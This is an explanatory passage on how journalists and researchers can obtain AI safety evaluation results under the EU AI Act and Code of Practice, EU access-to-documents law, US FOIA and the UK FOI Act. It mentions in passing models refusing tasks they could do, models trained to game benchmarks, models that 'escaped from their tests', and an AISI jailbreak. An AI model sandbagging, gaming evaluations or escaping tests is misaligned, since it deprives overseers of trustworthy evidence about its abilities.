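A voluntary Code of Practice explains what a good evaluation is and how to report one, which Article 55 does not. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They can follow the chapter to show that they comply with the Act; otherwise, they must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

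Under the chapter, published as *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer sends the AI Office a model report that includes:

- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring method and any comparison with humans;
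- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or a justification for not using one;
- a high-level account of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ.

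The random samples are the most unusual item, because the American state laws require only summaries and even a 200-page system card contains only examples its developer selected. Five samples are too few to check a score, but because the developer is not allowed to choose them, an official could see from them that a model refused a task it was able to do, or that the grading software misread an answer. The developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

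The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but the developer must still send an interim report that justifies releasing the model. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, which is close to the longest delay the Code permits even with an interim report.

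Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasoning, such as a serious incident or a near miss. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions. A model that a company uses only internally doesn't need its own report, so Anthropic would not have had to file one on Model 2. The six-month outlook should still give officials some warning of such a model.

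The Code's rules on incidents are stricter than California's. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was killed or injured. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks. The Hugging Face hack looks like an incident of this kind, although the report would have gone to officials, not the public.

If Fennick had signed the Code, then when it released Fennick 4 in May 2026, it would have had to send the AI Office the two virology scores above its danger threshold, five random transcripts from each relevant test, and its reasons for releasing the model anyway. It would also have had to send the contracted laboratory's report if the contract allowed it. The Code does not list internal memos, but Fennick would have had to describe how it reached its decision.

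### The condition for publishing a summary

The Code also has a weak rule on publication. Developers publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results, and developers can skip it for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

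Outside scientists and businesses that build on a model assess its risks, as the AI Office does, so they may need a published summary of the report. A developer could argue that publication is hardly ever necessary, because the Office has the whole report and can assess the risk itself. That argument is weaker, but the developer makes the first decision, and an outsider who disagrees has no copy of the report to prove that a summary was needed.

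The Code does not prohibit a developer from publishing the full report, and one way to give the AI Office access is "through a publicly accessible link".

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the chapter relevant to this section. Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* when the first list came out. Meta still had not signed in January 2026, and neither had Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

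Companies that refuse to sign the code are still bound by the Act. Like Google, Meta must evaluate any model with systemic risk and document the results, but it has not agreed to use a set format or to report at launch. The AI Office may have to ask for the results and then argue about whether they are sufficient. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Act does require the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

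### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents.

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to demand the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. That phrase could cover Fennick's internal memo, as long as the Commission explained why it needed the memo. If the documents are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

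The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how such tests work. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the testers asked and train its next model to answer them well.

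When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible rule, though the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them. The experts must keep what they learn confidential. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish the results, so the public could learn nothing from a European test even if it were much more thorough than METR's reviews of Anthropic.

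The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access. The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's other duties on these models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

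#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents AI providers before the regulator.

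In one set of requests, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. It has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content a year after the duty to publish took effect, although the deadline for some of their older models may be 2027.

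The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems under the Act, a company may lawfully leave a simple request unanswered. But the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of a general-purpose model for not complying, so such a developer would be unwise to ignore one.

On September 11, after the disclosures about models that had escaped from their tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also raised the possibility of recalling models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing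 the most advanced models.

The Commission has not published the companies' answers to these requests, though the answers may be the most valuable evidence on outside testing that any regulator has collected.

Outsiders can do little to prompt an investigation. The AI Office has a public complaints form, but according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Only a business that builds on another company's model can formally complain that the developer has broken those duties. Employees and contractors can report anonymously. Anyone else, including a journalist who suspects that a developer never filed its model report, can only write to the AI Office informally.

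### What confidentiality covers

Article 55 makes everything that officials obtain under it subject to Article 78, the Act's general confidentiality rule. That rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security.

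Article 78 does not ban all disclosure. Officials must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the EU's law on access to documents. When two EU laws conflict like this, the courts usually try to apply both, giving neither automatic priority.

The same article also requires officials to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation for at least ten years after release. But nobody can request a document from the Commission once the Commission has deleted it, so anyone who wants a model report should probably ask early.

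### Asking the Commission for a model report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every EU citizen, and every person or organisation based in a member state, a right of access to documents held by the Commission. Requesters don't have to give a reason. The regulation covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote, so it should cover a model report once the AI Office has a copy. A developer might try to avoid this by letting officials read the report only on its own servers, and the Commission could then argue that it did not hold the document.

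The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again or doesn't answer, the requester can sue in the EU's General Court within about two months or complain to the European Ombudsman. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free but doesn't produce a binding decision. The loser in the General Court can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Even a requester who wins may not get the document straight away, because the court annuls the refusal and the Commission then has to decide again.

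#### Grounds for refusal

The obvious ground for refusing to release a model report is that disclosure would undermine the developer's commercial interests. The Commission normally consults the company before deciding, but the company cannot veto disclosure. Even if disclosure would harm those interests, the Commission must release the report if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also release any parts of a document that no exception covers. A similar exception protects investigations while they are under way.

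The exception for public security is stricter, because the Commission must refuse to release anything that would harm it, however great the public interest in disclosure. The exception would rightly cover a transcript about making a pathogen, but hardly the kind of score that competitors publish voluntarily.

Requesters often fail to show an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the courts expect more than a general appeal to transparency. A journalist asking for the report on Fennick 4 would do better to argue that Fennick promised the public a safety report in May and never published it, that customers are using the model in the meantime, and that the scores would show whether the company had followed its own rules. A requester could not make the first argument about most companies.

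The Commission can sometimes refuse access to a document without examining it. For its investigations of cartels, mergers and state subsidies, the courts accept a general presumption that disclosing anything in the file would cause harm. This is largely because the rules for those investigations let only certain parties see the file, and a public right of access would make that restriction pointless. The July 2026 regulation has similar limits. The company under investigation can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings, and only its outside lawyers and experts can see unredacted documents. A court might therefore well accept a presumption for the AI Office's investigation files.

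The July regulation's ban on disclosing business secrets covers documents obtained for formal proceedings that could end in a fine, whereas a model report filed at launch is a routine filing, and its developer may not be under investigation. Even in formal proceedings, the Commission can release information over a company's objection if it finds "an overriding interest in its disclosure", after giving the company at least a week's notice.

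Requests for the Commission's own papers are more likely to succeed. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, used one to obtain internal documents about the drafting of the AI Act. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reported that these documents showed the Commission's trade department pressing for narrower access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. A requester could also ask for a list of the model reports received, with their dates, or for the AI Office's letters about a late report. Those documents would contain few trade secrets and would show whether a developer had filed on time.

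### How drug trial reports became public

A long dispute about medicines is the best guide to how the courts might treat a model report. A company that wants to sell a new drug across the EU submits clinical study reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Each describes the design, methods and results of a trial, often over thousands of pages. Like a model report, a clinical study report is a company's detailed account of tests on its own product, written for a regulator.

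The EMA used to keep these reports secret. In 2007 two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs because they suspected that published articles gave a biased picture of the trials. The EMA refused on commercial grounds. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who examined the documents, found no commercially confidential information in them and criticised the refusal. The agency relented in 2010 and began releasing reports on request.

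Drug companies then sued to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing study reports. In 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked for a study report on Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC Therapeutics, which makes Translarna, wanted the whole report kept confidential. The EMA decided to release it but redact some material, including details of laboratory methods and PTC's discussions with the US regulator. PTC argued that a general presumption of confidentiality should cover such reports, and that competitors could use this one to get their own products approved.

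PTC lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in January 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*, the Court of Justice held that a regulator may apply a general presumption of confidentiality but doesn't have to, and can instead examine the document and decide passage by passage. A company that objects must then identify the passages concerned and explain how releasing them would specifically harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. PTC had mostly claimed that the report was confidential as a whole, which was not enough. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended deciding for PTC.

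#### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of the judgment for AI is its demand for specifics. If the Commission decided to disclose the results in a model report, the developer could not prevent it by marking every page confidential. The developer would have to show how disclosing each result would harm it, the kind of detail that the court in California found missing from xAI's claims. The Commission could also follow the EMA's approach to redaction, removing test questions and dangerous answers from a model report while disclosing the scores, an outline of the methods and the reasons for releasing the model.

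However, PTC was suing a regulator that wanted to publish. The judgment allows an agency to release such reports but does not require it to. A requester whom the AI Office refused would have to argue that no presumption applied to model reports, or that the refusal was wrong. *PTC* is less useful for either argument. It also offers little guidance on when the public interest outweighs commercial harm, because the EMA had concluded that releasing the redacted report would not cause such harm.

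The surrounding law is also less favourable to disclosure than it is for drugs. Under EU clinical trials legislation, study reports should not generally count as commercially confidential once a drug is authorised, whereas the AI Act points officials to a confidentiality rule. Drug companies also enjoy a period in which rivals may not rely on their trial data to get a competing product approved, so they lose less by publishing. AI developers have no equivalent protection, and a model report contains information that a competitor would want, such as training methods and plans for the next six months. A model report might also help someone commit mass murder, which a clinical study report is very unlikely to do.

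The argument from democratic oversight is weaker for AI as well. The EMA recommends whether a drug should be approved, and outsiders need the trial data to judge whether its recommendation was right. The AI Office receives a model report but doesn't approve the model. However, this difference can also support disclosure, because the public has more reason to want to see the developer's evidence if no authority has checked that a model is safe to sell.

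Delay may be the biggest problem. PTC persuaded the courts to suspend the release while it fought the case, which took more than four years. A drug study is still useful after that long if doctors still prescribe the drug, but an AI developer would probably have retired the model by then. The safety report would be useful mainly for historical research and lawsuits.

### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

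Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already forces some technology companies to publish risk assessments. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Every year a designated service must assess the systemic risks it creates and pay for an independent audit. It must publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response to the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. The company may remove confidential information from the public versions, but it has to send the full reports to the Commission and explain what it removed.

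Unlike the Code of Practice, the Digital Services Act doesn't let a company decide whether publication is necessary. It also covers different harms. Companies must consider illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and users' physical and mental health. Many of these are everyday harms that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A published assessment might therefore discuss whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but would probably contain little about biological weapons.

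The law covers a chatbot if it is part of a service the Commission has designated. xAI's Grok is available on the social network X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X after manipulated sexually explicit images made with Grok appeared there, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

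The Commission first has to decide whether a standalone chatbot counts as either a search engine or a platform. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, and at the end of that year the Commission was assessing whether to designate it. A designation limited to search could leave out the long private conversations that cause most concern about mental health.

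A public report can appear more than a year after the Commission designates a service. The service has four months before its main duties apply, and the first audit can take another year. The Commission designated the first large platforms in April 2023, and they published their first risk assessments and audits in November 2024.

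## Freedom-of-information requests and the records of government testers

Freedom-of-information laws in the United States and the United Kingdom cover only records that public bodies hold, just as the European Commission can release a model report only if it has a copy. Nobody can use these laws to demand a document from OpenAI or Google, so requests can obtain safety test results only if officials ran the tests or a developer gave officials its results. A legislature can exempt even those records from disclosure, as California did with the reports that developers file under SB 53.

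The main places to ask are therefore the two government testing centres, AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US.

### What the testers have and what they publish

Neither centre can force a developer to hand over a model. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The testers can get more access than customers do. When the two centres compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American rivals in July 2026, they ran the American models with safeguards switched off, to see everything the models could do. They therefore hold unpublished transcripts and scores, their emails to the companies, and whatever documents the companies sent them.

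The centres used to publish results for named American models. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. CAISI, which is housed in the US standards institute NIST, has since published assessments mostly of Chinese models. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security.

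In early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI kept testing models for the government in the meantime.

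Two senior members of Congress objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked the reports. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer reported on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told it to study them.

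The halt had exceptions. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in July it published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI. In a simulated attack on a company's network, CAISI (2026) and AISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. In a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models. The two centres named the Chinese models, but in the text they described the American ones only as a group.

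*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8 carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". The government's website largely supports this. By early December, NIST's news list included new CAISI guidance on responding to incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, but no assessment of a model later than Kimi K3. CAISI seems to have resumed publishing advice on how to test models, but not the results of its own tests. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

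The AI Security Institute publishes more, but it usually reports overall trends rather than results for each model. Some of its findings on particular models, such as the jailbreak it found for GPT-5.3-Codex, have appeared in the developers' system cards, where the developer decides what to include.

AISI also lost early access to some American models in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the US. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Cairncross's office had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico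 report summarised in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A records request can't produce results from a test that never took place. AISI can still test these models once they are on sale, but without the developer's help it has to use the public versions with their safeguards in place, so it will learn less about what the models could do without those safeguards.

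### A request in the United States

A reporter who wants the separate scores behind those averages for American models can request them from NIST under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The request must describe the records clearly enough for NIST's staff to find them, but the reporter doesn't have to give a reason or be an American.

The request must be for an agency record, roughly a document that the agency created or obtained and controls when the request arrives. Scores that CAISI's staff calculated should qualify, but a table that a developer showed them on its own computer probably does not. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government had the right to obtain the data but had never used that right, so the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records.

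Whether FOIA applies also depends on which office has the record. The law covers ordinary departments and some White House offices, but not the president's closest advisers. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that it doesn't cover the National Security Council either. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting alone wouldn't remove CAISI's files from FOIA. But some officials have suggested moving the centre into the White House, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and FOIA coverage would then depend on which part of the White House it joined.

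The agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances. By then it must say what it will release and which exemptions it relies on, but it can send the documents later. A requester who shows an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, and the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days. Agencies often miss these deadlines, and when they do, the requester can sue immediately.

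FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them are likely to come up in a request about AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone outside it.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

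Since 2016, to withhold an exempt record, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it, unless another law forbids the release. The agency must still release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If one page of a 40-page CAISI report explains how to exploit a software flaw, CAISI should black out that page and release the other 39.

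A requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and then go to a federal court. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency has to prove that its exemptions apply. Because the requester can't see the documents, the agency normally has to provide a *Vaughn* index (named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, 1973), which lists each withheld record with a description and the reason for withholding it. The judge may also read the records in private, but judges tend to defer to officials on national security. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) quotes a judge in Washington who said that Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended, in that case, on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

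### Why Exemption 4 suits developers

Exemption 4 is the most likely obstacle to getting test results that aren't classified. For decades, an agency using it usually had to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abolished that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. The paper won in the lower courts because the evidence of competitive harm was too weak. The department did not appeal, but a supermarket trade group took the case to the Supreme Court and won. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether the government's promise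 is necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show genuine harm to the company's business.

Information that a developer gives CAISI under a voluntary agreement fits this test well. The developer shares it only with a few officials and can ask for a promise of confidentiality in the agreement. Courts also read "commercial" broadly, so a score for a product on sale counts as commercial information. Under FOIA, a court can't order disclosure of information covered by Exemption 4 just because the public would benefit, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to release such information without legal authority.

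Requesters have lost similar cases about safety. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), an advocacy group wanted safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given to the US nuclear regulator. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the regulator could withhold the reports because the industry body did not normally make them public. The court reasoned that companies would volunteer less information if officials released it. In 2023 the same court let the aviation regulator withhold documents about its review of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had been in two fatal crashes. The passengers' group seeking the documents pointed to promises of transparency by Boeing and the regulator, but the court did not accept that such general promises removed the protection. A requester who relied on an AI company's pledge to be open about safety would probably lose too.

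The reporter asking about the American models has one fairly good argument left, which is that Exemption 4 applies to information "obtained from a person", and CAISI produced these scores itself. In 1999 a federal judge in Washington accepted this kind of argument about the government's own analysis in an audit. The developer would reply that CAISI could produce the scores only because the company had lent it a model without safeguards, and that they reveal something confidential about that model. The Boeing decision helps the developer here too, because the court let the regulator withhold some of its own comments that would have revealed Boeing's information. It is hard to predict who would win, though a bare score reveals less than an engineer's comments.

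The reporter could also argue that disclosure would harm nobody. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), about trial records for another Duchenne drug, a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency using Exemption 4 must foresee harm to the company's commercial interests. The journalist lost because the drug company had explained in detail how competitors could use the material. A developer may struggle to explain how competitors could use one hacking-test score if it has already published several others in its system card.

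The fear that companies would stop cooperating is a serious one, because CAISI has no other way to get models before release. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with it after the joint reports of 2024, which named their models. The companies had presumably agreed to publication, so their example is better evidence for agreeing on disclosure in advance than for forcing it afterwards.

### The classified benchmark

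President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models. The benchmarking process is classified and measures what a model can do in cyberattacks. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

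The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can have the government decide whether a model is covered. The developer then gives the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else gets the model, and the two sides choose "trusted partners" who may use it early. The order states that it does not require a licence.

Officials have good reasons to classify the benchmark. A foreign government that knew the questions could work out which attacks American agencies can detect, and a developer could train its model to score well or badly on purpose. But scores on a classified test are likely to be classified too, even though many would reveal nothing about the questions. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that the public will have no way to obtain the criteria or the results through a freedom-of-information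 request. FOIA still applies to the agencies involved, but Exemption 1 would cover nearly everything a requester wanted, and a 1959 statute also protects information about the NSA's activities from disclosure.

Someone who wants government test results has a better chance of getting those from biological and chemical tests than anything the NSA has handled, because the classified benchmark is about hacking. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still assigns the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities, and lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the subjects. Exemption 4 would remain an obstacle.

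### The Protect Democracy case

The most important FOIA dispute over AI testing so far concerns the rules of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, rather than any test scores. On August 3, 2026, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but declined to describe it, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Several technology companies went to Washington the next day to review the proposal, and the White House had no plans to show it to anyone else, according to Forlini (2026), in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed*.

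On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors the use of executive power, sent requests to Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text and for records on its participating companies and legal authority. It also asked for three kinds of record about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws.

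The group asked for expedited processing because developers were releasing new models every few weeks, and each might go through a review that outsiders could not see. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the agencies' responses. The cyber director's office said it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not answer the request for expedited processing within ten days. The science office told the group to deliver its request another way.

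Protect Democracy sued on September 1, only 25 days after its first requests. It could sue that early because it was challenging the refusal to expedite them. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed the same day, asked the court to order expedited processing while the case continued. The complaint stated that the group was not requesting classified information, the benchmarks or the thresholds. Even if the group had won completely, the records would therefore have shown how the government decides who gets a model early, but not how any model performed.

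Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter in September urging the White House to publish the same document.

By September 15 the two sides had agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, documents given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. Narrowing a request often helps, because the agency has less to search and fewer excuses for delay. In this case the administration replied quickly but refused to release the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

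On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, not even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what was in the *Vaughn* index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
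| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The agencies will have the most trouble defending their use of Exemption 1 for the framework. A White House official treated it as unclassified in August, but in October the government wrote that releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security". A 2009 order on classification sometimes allows an agency to classify a document after somebody has requested it, but a senior official has to review that document individually. The government could also argue that the official in August was wrong or meant something else, though a judge would at least want an explanation.

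Exemption 3 also looks doubtful for the same document. The agencies relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A set of rules that officials wrote and showed to companies seems to fall outside that protection, unless it repeats what companies told them.

Exemption 5 protects discussions before a decision, but usually not the decision itself. If the July 31 document was the final framework, the government can't easily call it deliberation. If it was a draft, as the word "proposal" in August might suggest, the government has a better case for withholding it. But then the official who called it finished was wrong, and a later version ought to exist. The agencies may also have lost some of this protection by showing the text to outside companies.

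Withholding the draft executive order is a more ordinary use of Exemption 5, since a president's lawyers and advisers need to be able to argue about a draft in private. Oddly, the agencies offered this draft, which dates from nine days before Trump signed the order, as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If they found no other record on the subject, either nobody in the four agencies had written a final account of which law allowed the programmes, or the search missed it.

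The government's argument is strongest for the emails about trusted partners. It said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists, and courts have long regarded customer lists as commercial information. Still, it's hard to believe that the agencies could release nothing from 46 pages of emails. An email's date or the number of partners approved wouldn't reveal any customer's name, and the agencies had already listed the range of dates in the index.

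Despite the refusal, the index showed the framework's title, date and length of seven pages. It also showed that the government was clearing trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished. That date fits the period when Commerce had suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then let selected organisations back in, and when OpenAI agreed to limit new models to partners the government had vetted. The index listed no document setting out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, one of the four things Protect Democracy had requested.

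Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed. Protect Democracy can still ask the judge to reject them, to read the seven pages in private or to order a better search. A victory would make the government's testing procedure public. It wouldn't establish whether the government must release test results. A request for those would raise questions about Exemption 4 that this one mostly avoided.

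### The British act

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 works in much the same way, but it gives requesters an important advantage. Under most exemptions, a public body can withhold a record only if the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. British reporters can therefore usually argue that the public interest favours disclosure, which American reporters can't do when a record is withheld under Exemption 4.

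AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so requests go there. The department has 20 working days to answer, and may take longer to weigh the public interest. It can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600, equivalent to 24 hours of work under the rules.

Four grounds for refusal matter most for a request about AI tests.

The most obvious exemption is national security, under section 24. The department must show that it needs the exemption to safeguard national security, and must then weigh the public interest. The exemption could justify withholding a transcript about a pathogen or a method for attacking a bank. Withholding a finding that a model's safeguards failed is harder to justify if the developer has already fixed them.

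If the information came from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, or relates to it, section 23 applies instead and there is no public-interest test. AISI works on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so some of AISI's cyber results may be exempt for this reason alone.

Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else in confidence. It has no formal public-interest test either, although a public body can disclose the information if it would have a public-interest defence in court. The exemption fits an internal report that a developer sent to AISI, but it is a poor fit for AISI's own scores, which AISI did not obtain from the developer. It also shouldn't normally cover an agreement that AISI negotiated with a developer, because both sides wrote it.

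The department would probably have to rely on section 43 to withhold AISI's own scores. That section protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but it requires the department to weigh the public interest. A requester could argue that millions of people use the model, that the score contains no dangerous instructions, and that competitors publish comparable figures.

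The department could answer that AISI depends on the developers' goodwill and would lose access if it published results against their wishes. AISI's loss of early access to four models in September 2026 gives this answer some support. But it is weak evidence about the effect of freedom-of-information requests, because nobody has suggested that either company was reacting to one.

Records of joint tests may be harder to obtain because the UK act exempts information whose disclosure would harm relations with another country, including confidential information from that country's government. The department might use this exemption to withhold anything CAISI contributed to the Kimi K3 assessment. It makes sense to ask both governments for their records of the test, because each has to apply its own law to its own copy.

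A requester who is refused first asks the department to review the refusal and can then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Complaining is free, and the Commissioner's decision is binding, unlike the European Ombudsman's findings. Either side can appeal to a tribunal, and then to a higher tribunal on points of law.

### How AISI's department has handled requests

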